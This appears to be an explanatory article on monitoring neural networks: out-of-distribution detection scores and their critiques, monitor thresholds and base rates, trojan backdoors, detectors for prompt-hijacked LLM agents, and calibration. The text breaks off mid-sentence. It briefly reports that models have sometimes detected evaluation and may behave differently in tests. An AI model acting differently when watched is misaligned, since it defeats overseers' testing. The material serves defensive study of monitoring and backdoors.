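# Anomaly detection, uncertainty estimation and trojan detection for monitoring neural networks

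## What it means to monitor a neural network, and how a monitor is judged

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on examples. People don't write the resulting rules themselves, and in most cases they can't read them off the weights. A monitor is an additional procedure that scores the network or its inputs, outputs or internals so that people can flag unusual or unsafe cases. Researchers have built monitors for the vision systems of cars and drones, for chatbots, and for AI agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools such as mail clients and web browsers.

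Operators need monitors because a network's output alone omits much of what they want to know. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of run-time monitors, describes a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. Its training images come from Cityscapes, a collection of driving scenes with no class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network has to label it as something else, and that label looks no different from a correct one.

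The number beside the label is not much help either. A classifier usually ends with a step called the softmax, which turns the raw scores $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ for the classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results look like probabilities, but they add up to one whether the input is a clear photograph or random noise. The formula does not guarantee that answers with a value of 0.97 are right 97 times in 100, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that networks can assign high values to wrong answers. So an operator who sees only "road, 0.97" cannot tell whether the network was trained on similar scenes, whether the 0.97 is reliable, what computation led to the label, or whether somebody deliberately trained the network to give that label.

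### Four tools, and where the grouping comes from

The practice of treating these doubts together comes from two documents. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a roadmap by researchers at UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, divided safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Its monitoring section covered anomaly detection, "representative" outputs (calibrated and honest ones), and hidden functionality. In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published a list of open problems aimed at existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's long-term future. Its monitoring section covered anomaly detection, interpretable uncertainty, Trojan horse models and transparency. The 2022 list moved honesty to alignment and made transparency a separate problem.

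The methods are grouped by the question they are used to answer rather than by technique, and the techniques overlap. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest that anomaly detectors and transparency tools could both help find trojans.

Anomaly detectors flag unfamiliar inputs. They typically score each new input by how far it departs from a trusted set of examples on which the model behaves normally. Much of the work concerns out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. However, Ferreira and colleagues point out that some out-of-distribution inputs do no harm and that networks also fail on ordinary ones, so they prefer to test monitors on the network's actual errors. An evaluator must first decide whether a detector should catch unfamiliar inputs or errors, because all the results depend on which cases count as bad.

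Uncertainty estimation assesses how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. To be useful to an operator, an estimate should be calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often the model is right. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, if a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is also calibrated, but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

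A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only under a chosen condition, the trigger. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a face-recognition system that controls a building's door and works correctly for almost everyone, but that an attacker has trained to admit anyone wearing one particular piece of jewellery. A test on ten thousand ordinary faces would not reveal this, since none of them wears the jewellery. An attacker can plant a trojan by editing the weights or by slipping poisoned examples into the training data, which gets easier as developers train on material scraped from the web. Many products may also share one upstream model, so a single trojan can spread to all of them. Adversarial examples are a different attack, in which the attacker leaves the model alone and crafts a misleading input after training. Hendrycks and Woodside were also interested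 in trojans as practice for finding models that behave well until some condition changes, even if nobody planted the behaviour, though they list doubts about how well the practice would carry over.

Transparency research tries to make the model's inner workings understandable to people by studying activations, the numbers a network computes internally, layer by layer, while processing an input. Ferreira and colleagues describe early layers as holding the raw detail of the data and later layers as holding more of its interpretation. The activations at any one layer form a list of numbers, a vector $h$.

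A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on these vectors to detect one property. The builder collects inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it, runs them all through the network, and records $h$ at a chosen layer each time. The simplest common kind of probe then needs only a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, fitted so that the score

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

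comes out near 1 for inputs with the property and near 0 for the rest. The network has to compute $h$ anyway, so the extra cost at run time is tiny. On the other hand, a probe can only detect a property that somebody thought of and could supply examples of. A good score also shows only that the activations carry information about the property, which falls short of showing that the network uses it. The choice of layer is a problem too: Ferreira and colleagues found that different layers and methods do best on different data sets, with no settled guidance on which to pick.

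### What monitoring does to risk

Hendrycks and Woodside place all this in a formula from risk analysis:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines a hazard as a source of danger, with its severity and prevalence. Exposure is the extent to which people or property meet the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by switching to milder chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing.

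Both Hendrycks and Mazeika and the 2022 list match monitoring to exposure. The 2021 roadmap gives the example of a warning sign on a wet floor, which leaves the floor wet but leads people to walk around it. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the formula notional and say that the multiplication sign merely indicates interaction, so the formula is not suited to calculating risk. It does describe how monitoring helps. A monitor leaves a dangerous model as dangerous as it was, and lowers the risk only if a person or an automatic safeguard acts on the warning in time.

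### Before release, at run time, and with what access

An inspector examines a model before anyone relies on it, for instance by scanning a downloaded model for trojans. A run-time monitor scores the inputs, outputs or activations of a model in use, case by case. The 2021 roadmap counts both as monitoring. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, use the term only for the period after deployment and give several reasons why tests before release are not enough. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs at different times. Models have also sometimes detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests.

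Run-time monitoring can't replace inspection either. By the time a trigger turns up in live traffic, the attacker is already using the trojan.

At both stages, the tools people can use depend on their access to the model. A developer can read a model's weights and activations, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model. A customer who uses a model through a company's online service generally sees only the text it produces and sometimes probabilities. They can't run a probe or scan the weights, but they can ask the same question several times and compare the answers.

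A monitor that reads only the inputs needs no access to the model, which makes it easy to build and maintain separately. But Ferreira and colleagues argue that such a monitor will have trouble anticipating the model's mistakes, because two networks trained on the same data can learn different features.

### Score, threshold and response

A run-time monitor has three parts: a score for each case, which is higher when the case looks worse; a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm; and a response to the alarm. According to Ferreira and colleagues, most studies of monitors for machine-learning systems do not cover the response. Yet the response can be the hard part. A self-driving car can hand control to the human driver, which is hazardous when there is no time to react, or brake hard, which is hazardous on a motorway. Chatbot operators have gentler options, such as logging a conversation,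 sending it to a reviewer or blocking the reply.

Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold. The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of bad cases that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate and can raise both, so a detection rate means very little without its false-positive rate.

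Developers often choose a false-positive rate they can tolerate and set the threshold to produce that rate on harmless examples. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each of several chatbot monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of the messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a second public collection filtered in the same way. A monitor's false-positive rate therefore depends on the traffic it receives, and an operator whose users change has to measure it again.

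Researchers often compare monitors without fixing a threshold by using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the false-positive range, including rates too high for any operator to tolerate. Suppose monitor A ranks 80% of bad cases above every harmless case and scores the other 20% as if they were harmless. Its AUROC is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. Monitor B ranks every bad case above 90% of the harmless cases and below the remaining 10%, so its AUROC is also 0.9. At a false-positive rate of 1%, monitor A detects about 80% of bad cases and monitor B detects none.

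### When bad cases are rare

The base rate is the fraction of cases a monitor sees that are bad. AUROC, the detection rate and the false-positive rate do not depend on it. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
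| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,094 alarms, 95 are real. That is 0.94%, or about 105 false alarms for every true one. The share of alarms that are real is the monitor's precision. With $b$ for the base rate, $D$ for the detection rate and $F$ for the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bD}{bD+(1-b)F}$$

On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the same monitor would have a precision of 99%. In the live service, precision would still be only 0.99% even if the monitor detected all 100 harmful requests. Lowering the false-positive rate would improve precision much more. For half the alarms to be real, that rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, or one harmless request in roughly 10,500.

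Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, show how the attack rate affects a detector's precision. A hijacked agent is one that follows instructions an attacker has hidden in, for example, a web page or an e-mail it reads. In eleven earlier evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous agents, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share. One of the simple detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained reached an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the proportion of "hard negatives" among the harmless sessions moved that precision between 0.039 and 0.117. The 2% is an assumption, since the true share of hijacked sessions is unknown, but a lower share would reduce the precision further.

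Demonstrating a very low false-positive rate also takes many harmless test cases. If a monitor raises no alarm on 300 of them, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true false-positive rate is no higher than about 1%. To support a claim of one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 harmless cases with no alarms. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, allows for this uncertainty by using the lowest plausible detection rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate to compute precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. If it used the observed false-positive rate instead, any detector that raised no false alarms in the test would get a precision of 100% at every base rate.

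A monitor with a precision under 1% can still be useful. In the worked example, a reviewer finds 95 harmful requests by reading the 10,094 that were flagged, while finding as many by picking requests at random would mean reading about 950,000. Still, reading the flagged requests at two minutes each takes more than 330 hours, and people who see a hundred false alarms for every real one tend to stop paying attention. Hendrycks and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and say it is why detectors need a low false-alarm rate as well as high recall. A monitor that scores every step of a long agent session also has many chances to raise a false alarm.

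The precision a monitor needs depends on the response to its alarms. If acting on a correct alarm brings a benefit $g$ and acting on a false one does harm $c$, then acting on alarms does more good than harm on average once precision exceeds $c/(g+c)$. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) estimates this break-even precision for one mild response, in which a language model rethinks a step of its reasoning after an external monitor flags it. Rethinking a sound step sometimes spoils a correct answer, but rethinking corrects enough wrong answers that accuracy could improve overall even if more than 70% of the monitor's flags were mistaken. The figure varied considerably between models and settings. If the response is to lock a user's account or stop a vehicle, acting on a false alarm might do ten times as much harm as acting on a correct one does good, which raises the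 break-even precision to 91%.

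## Detecting images of classes a classifier never learned

An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to label an airplane as one or the other, just as the street-scene network had to mislabel the dog. An anomaly detector should flag the airplane before anyone relies on the label.

Researchers call it a semantic shift when images come from a class the classifier never learned. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, such as from photographs to cartoons, so the correct label is still one the classifier learned. A semantic shift is near if the new class resembles the known ones, as a wolf resembles a dog, and far if it doesn't, as with an airplane.

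Papers on the subject usually report AUROC and FPR95. To compute FPR95, the tester sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measures the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. The name is confusing because it treats familiar images as the positives. In the terms used so far, FPR95 is the share of bad cases a monitor misses at a false-positive rate of 5%, called the "miss rate" below.

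Detection depends heavily on how much the new images differ from the training images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested detectors on eight benchmarks that each contain a single kind of image. One detector, built on the features of a separate "teacher" network, had a miss rate of 1.09% on images from other domains and 81.21% on held-out classes from the same domain. The paper calls same-domain detection "largely unsolved".

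### Four methods and the reasoning behind them

The simplest score is the largest softmax value, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016:

$$s(x)=\max_c\, p(c\mid x)$$

A monitor flags images for which the classifier's maximum softmax probability is low. The hope is that the classifier will put most of the probability on one class when given a clear example of something it learned, and spread the probability across classes when given anything else.

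Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced it with an energy score. They computed it from the logits, which are the raw class scores $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ that go into the softmax:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i/T}$$

$T$ is a constant, usually 1, and a monitor flags images with high energy. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is close to minus that logit. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. As *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on plant-disease images, explains, the energy keeps the overall size of the logits that the softmax discards. For $T=1$ the two scores are linked by

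$$\log \max_c p(c\mid x)=E(x)+z_{\max}$$

Familiar images tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so adding the two cancels much of the useful signal. Liu and colleagues give the example of a familiar image and a photograph of a house number, which had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99. Their energies, −11.19 and −7.11, were much easier to tell apart.

Liu and colleagues also argue that training lowers the energy of the training images, so high energy should indicate an unlikely input. Gradient steps do tend to lower the energy of these images once the correct class has the highest logit. But the training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax and, like the softmax, doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit. The loss therefore doesn't force energy to be low on familiar images, and it doesn't constrain the energy of unfamiliar images at all.

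Mahalanobis distance, which Kimin Lee and colleagues brought to this problem in 2018, uses the activations of the last layer before the logits, usually called features. The builder runs the training images through the network, computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ for each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records how features vary around those means, and then measures how far a new image's features $h$ lie from the nearest class:

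$$D(x)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

The detector flags images with large distances. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives deviations less weight in directions where the features normally vary more. If the features vary independently, with variance 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a deviation of 2 adds $4/4=1$ to the distance in the first direction and $4/0.25=16$ in the second.

Outlier exposure (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) changes the training instead of the score. The developer collects a set of outliers, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}$, and adds a second term to the loss:

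$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x),y)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'),u)$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term, and $u$ is the uniform distribution over the known classes. A cat-dog classifier would learn to assign 50% probability to each class on every training outlier, and ideally would do the same on outliers it had not seen.

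Early results were encouraging. In 2020 Liu and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, against six other image sets. The average miss rate was 51.0% with the softmax score and 33.0% with the energy score. AUROC improved much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and got worse on two of the six sets. Extra training on outliers cut the miss rate to 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with an energy-based version. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the network was small and the test images were mostly textures, house numbers and scenes, which look little like CIFAR-10.

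### An airplane, a cat and two scores

Suppose the cat-dog classifier produces the logits below, and a monitor flags any image whose largest softmax value is under 0.9.

| Image | Logits | Largest softmax value | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | (11, 6) | 0.993 | −11.01 |
| Airplane | (6, 1) | 0.993 | −6.01 |
| Ambiguous cat | (2.1, 2.0) | 0.525 | −2.74 |

The airplane gets a score of $1/(1+e^{-5})=0.993$, so the monitor accepts it. Perhaps its outline activates a feature that separates cats from dogs. The ambiguous cat gets $1/(1+e^{-0.1})=0.525$, so the monitor flags it, even though the network was trained on cats.

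The clear cat and the airplane have the same softmax value, so only energy separates them. However, the airplane's energy is lower than the ambiguous cat's, so the energy score also ranks the airplane as the more familiar of the two. A threshold of −8 would flag the airplane, but any energy threshold that does so also flags the ambiguous cat.

### The 2025 critique

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, that such mistakes are built into the approach. A score based on logits measures how unsure the network is about which known label to assign, and a score based on features measures how unusual the features are, but the operator wants to know whether the image came from a different distribution. Training a classifier only on cats and dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes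 both from airplanes, and Li and colleagues conclude that applying a better formula to the same network can't fix this problem.

In their simplest demonstration, they trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. The network had never had to tell cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

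To measure how much information the features of larger networks hold, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and tested it on held-out features of both kinds. They did this for four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with three sources of unfamiliar images: ImageNet-OOD (objects from other classes), Textures, and iNaturalist (plants and animals). Even the oracle, which has labels that no real detector has, could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder sources. Li and colleagues call the gap between its AUROC and 1 irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because a linear oracle can miss a difference that a curved boundary would capture, and Mahalanobis distance draws curved boundaries. Still, a detector that has never seen the unfamiliar images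 will rarely find a boundary that the oracle couldn't.

Often the features held the information needed to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, but Mahalanobis distance didn't capture it. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, on the familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC, and recomputed the distance using only those. AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

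An operator can't choose directions this way, because doing so requires having the unfamiliar images in advance. The chosen directions also don't transfer to other datasets. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. An unfamiliar object may differ from ImageNet's objects in one set of features, and a sheet of striped fabric in another. The covariance matrix doesn't help choose between these sets of features, because it only describes how familiar images vary.

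Logit-based scores failed in both of the ways that the worked example shows. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects and could correctly take several labels, so the network spreads its probability even though the images are familiar. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of around 0.6 when they compared only those photographs with ImageNet-OOD. Networks were also so confident about the unfamiliar "striped" images in Textures that every logit-based score performed close to chance. Across 14 networks and the three sources of unfamiliar images, the softmax score had an average miss rate of 66.5%, and energy also missed more than 60%.

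### Attempts to repair the detectors

Much of the paper deals with proposed remedies. Adding a feature-based score to a logit-based one helped on Textures for some networks, but gave no consistent gain elsewhere. Results improved slowly with larger networks and more training data. With the largest network Li and colleagues tested, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle was still more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and the best real detector did worse than the oracle at every size. Some of the gains from scale arose because the networks had already been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes. A few improved abruptly after pre-training on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images.

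Ensembles, which combine several trained networks, are meant to capture uncertainty that comes from having too little data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, while airplanes remain just as unfamiliar to a cat-dog classifier. They illustrated this on a three-class problem with a related method, a Bayesian estimate over the weights of a network's last layer. Detection got worse as the training set grew, approaching that of a single ordinary network. The argument is convincing for a last layer, because enough data fix its weights and therefore its predictions for every input. It is less convincing for a whole network, because many settings of the weights can give the same predictions for every cat and dog but different ones for airplanes.

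Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the new-class benchmarks for a CIFAR-10 network. It did not help detect MNIST images, which are handwritten digits that look unlike any of the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images of familiar classes. A network trained to give uncertain predictions on a wide range of images will also give them on some images it could have labelled correctly.

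A developer could also add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network recognised bottles and cans as foreign but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

To detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, an operator needs a quantity that depends on the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability density of an input under the training distribution. Generative models seem better suited to the problem because they estimate $p(x)$, but that is only half of the ratio. Suppose familiar one-dimensional data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar data follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. Flagging points of low density under the true familiar distribution flags points far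 from 0 on either side and gives an AUROC of about 0.855. Li and colleagues point out that a badly wrong model, with its mean moved far to the left, does better. It flags points for being large, which is the best possible rule here and gives an AUROC of about 0.921.

They found the same pattern in real networks. Deliberately worsening the covariance estimate behind Mahalanobis distance made the model describe ImageNet features less well but detect ImageNet-OOD better. A diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, whose images it could often reconstruct accurately despite never having trained on them.

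The one-dimensional example also shows why people keep using density. Flagging large values works better only because the unfamiliar data lie to the right. If their mean were −2, that rule would give an AUROC of 0.079, while the density score would still give 0.855. An operator who doesn't know which side the unfamiliar data will come from has good reason to use the density score, even though its AUROC is lower when they lie to the right.

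### Replies to the critique

One reply is that the scores often work. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that AUROC stayed high across detectors for networks trained on CIFAR-10, whether the unfamiliar inputs were butterflies, digits or altered CIFAR images. The scores for these groups overlapped heavily, so a detector could flag an input without identifying what was wrong with it. Li and colleagues accept that detectors sometimes get reasonable benchmark results, so the disagreement is about how far those results carry over to real use. A factory that expects blank frames and pictures from the wrong camera can test a detector on examples of each, but nobody can list in advance everything a car will encounter on public roads.

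Another defence is to count only the network's actual errors as bad cases, as Ferreira and colleagues prefer when testing monitors. By that standard, it was correct to flag the ambiguous cat. If the softmax score of 0.525 is reliable, the label is wrong nearly half the time, and an operator would want to know. There is good evidence that simple scores detect errors well. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained on four image collections. Scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at separating right answers from wrong ones on familiar images, both for convolutional networks, the older standard design for vision, and for vision transformers.

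This defence doesn't cover the airplane, however, because "cat" is the wrong label and the monitor lets the image through at 0.993. A monitor that catches most errors on familiar images can still miss errors caused by new classes.

For new classes, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best score depended on the network and the size of the shift. They sorted collections of unfamiliar images into near, middle and far groups using distances computed by CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions. On convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit did best on near shifts, while scores based on the geometry of the features led as the shift grew. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores on middle and far shifts were mainly those that measure how much of a feature vector is lost when it is rebuilt from the directions typical of training images. The comparison only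 ranks the scores, so the top one may still be a poor detector. The dependence on the shift also fits the critique, since operators don't know in advance what kind of shift they'll face.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier offer a partial solution to this problem. They trained a predictor to recommend a shortlist of scores using only the geometry of a network's features, with no unfamiliar images from that network. When they moved from one convolutional design to another, the best score on the shortlist came 55 to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the strongest single score did. However, the shortlists averaged about eight scores out of 22, and an operator without unfamiliar images cannot tell which of the eight is best. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well as the recommended one.

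More accurate classifiers aren't always better at detecting images of classes they never learned. Li and colleagues found that detection with the softmax score generally improved with accuracy across 54 networks of many designs. But *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 differently trained networks of the same design and found that average detection performance first rose with accuracy and then fell.

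In July 2026, the independent researcher Vishnu Bindu Balachandran responded more directly to Li and colleagues in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, which he calls complementary to their work. When he tested a detector on scanned documents, its AUROC was 0.326, far below chance. The test was flawed because memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, had been in the training data. The detector correctly treated memos as familiar, but the test counted this as an error. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the networks, AUROC rose to 0.911.

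This suggests that some failures blamed on detectors are really failures of benchmarks, but Balachandran's own checks limit how many the mistake can explain. He derived a warning sign for the mistake and looked for it in 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar collections. He found it in one, which he attributes to a hard pair rather than a contaminated one. In 19 settings without the mistake, a classifier with access to labels separated the two groups with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. Li and colleagues found much the same gap between the oracle and real detectors. Balachandran's work has a single author and needs replication, but it supports the critique on the main point.

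### What learning theory proves

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) examines when any algorithm could succeed at this task, whereas experiments can only show that particular detectors fail. It uses the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning framework, in which a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training examples, gets as close as desired to the best achievable performance with high probability. The paper proves several impossibility theorems, each showing that no algorithm can do this under certain conditions. Some of those conditions may not hold in practice, and the paper also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in several practical settings.

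In the one-dimensional example, the training data all come from the familiar distribution, so they are the same whether the unfamiliar data will have mean 2 or mean −2. The best rule in one case is the worst in the other, and the learner cannot find out which case applies by collecting more familiar examples. The learner has to know or assume something about the unfamiliar data.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. Roughly, uniform learnability means that the same number of examples is enough for every problem in a family, while non-uniform learnability means that the number can depend on the problem. Several negative results become positive when only non-uniform learnability,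 the weaker requirement, is needed. Garov and Chaudhuri give an algorithm for every learnable case and analyze how many examples it needs.

Li and colleagues recommend developing methods that estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Any such method will need an assumption about what that other distribution might be, and its accuracy will be limited by how good that assumption is. None of this guarantees that a softmax or Mahalanobis detector will work on a particular network.

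### From images to text

The same scores can also fail on language models. Li and colleagues tested them on BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. BART was 96.3% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. On pairs drawn from image captions, four logit-based scores missed 95 to 96%, no better than flagging 5% of the inputs at random. On pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia, they missed 83 to 88%. The caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so many of the unflagged answers may have been correct, which would leave fewer errors for a monitor to detect.

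"Unfamiliar" is also harder to define for text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as out-of-distribution if its probability under the training distribution falls below some small number. This is workable for a model with one narrow job, such as the paper's example of a summariser trained on BBC articles, which tended to output "All images are copyrighted" when it received articles from CNN. The paper lists several obstacles to applying the definition to a general-purpose language model. The training data are often secret, and they are so broad that it is hard to find text that clearly lies outside them. Developers also train these models in several phases on different material, so there is no single training distribution. For example, a crude insult may be common in the web text of the first phase and almost absent from the curated conversations of a later one.

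Hofmann and colleagues mostly avoid these problems by working with summarisers and translators, and try to fix a technical weakness instead. A language model produces a feature vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and earlier detectors averaged the vectors before computing Mahalanobis distance. Averaging can erase the anomaly. Suppose familiar texts consist of one token near $(1,1)$ and one near $(-1,-1)$, while unfamiliar texts have tokens near $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both averages are $(0,0)$. Their method, AP-OOD, computes a weighted average

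$$\bar z=\sum_s a_s z_s,\qquad a_s=\frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot z_s}}{\sum_t e^{\beta\, w\cdot z_t}}$$

where $z_s$ is the vector for token $s$, $w$ is a direction learned from familiar text, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the average favours tokens that match $w$. The method uses many such directions and adds up the squared deviations from what is normal along each. With $\beta=0$ all tokens count equally, and with enough directions the method reduces to the old Mahalanobis distance.

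On a summariser trained on BBC articles, AP-OOD reduced the average miss rate on four other kinds of text to 4.67%, from 27.84% for the best earlier method. On English-to-French translation, it reduced the rate only from 77.08% to 70.37%, so it still missed most of the unfamiliar text. Hofmann and colleagues add that good results on a few collections may not mean that a detector works on unfamiliar text in general, because most possible kinds remain untested.

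In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of what the model was trained on by choosing a distribution themselves. They trust about 40,000 harmless prompts from public collections and treat anything sufficiently unlike them as a possible threat. Three ready-made models turn each prompt into vectors. The detector then computes statistics about the prompt's neighbours, such as whether it is as close to a safe prompt as neighbouring safe prompts normally are to each other. A simple density model fitted to the safe prompts turns these statistics into a score. Building the detector requires no harmful examples, so in principle it could catch attacks nobody has seen before.

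On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social-media posts, the detector flagged 2.0% of safe prompts at a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive posts, while the best competing system flagged 52%. But the safe prompts were mostly instructions to a chatbot and the offensive texts were posts, so the detector may have relied as much on writing style as on harmfulness. It did much worse where harmful requests resemble ordinary ones. On XSTest, a collection of short prompts that are hard to judge by their wording, its two versions reached AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.68, while DuoGuard, a classifier trained on examples of harmful text, reached 0.84.

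## Keeping a classifier's confidence calibrated when its inputs change

An outdoor camera will eventually produce images spoiled by fog, snow or a failing sensor. Ferreira and colleagues count all of these as covariate shifts. Unlike the airplane shown to the cat-dog classifier, these images still have a correct label among the known ones, but the classifier will get more of them wrong. The errors would do less damage if confidence fell along with accuracy. If a classifier is right on 60% of foggy images and its average confidence on them is also 60%, its operator still gets a usable warning.

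In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether image classifiers stay calibrated when their inputs change. They trained the classifiers on clean images and tested them on images corrupted in 16 ways, such as Gaussian blur, at five levels of intensity each.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into bins $B_1,\ldots,B_S$ by confidence, which here means the largest softmax value. In each bin the tester compares the average confidence with the accuracy, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ predictions:

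$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s)-\text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 images and three bins:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.030 |

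The ECE is 0.070. The classifier is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two, but these errors don't cancel because the ECE uses their absolute values.

ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins. It also gives a perfect score of zero to a model that, like the forecaster with the yearly average, ignores the image and always gives each class its overall frequency. Researchers therefore often add the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth:

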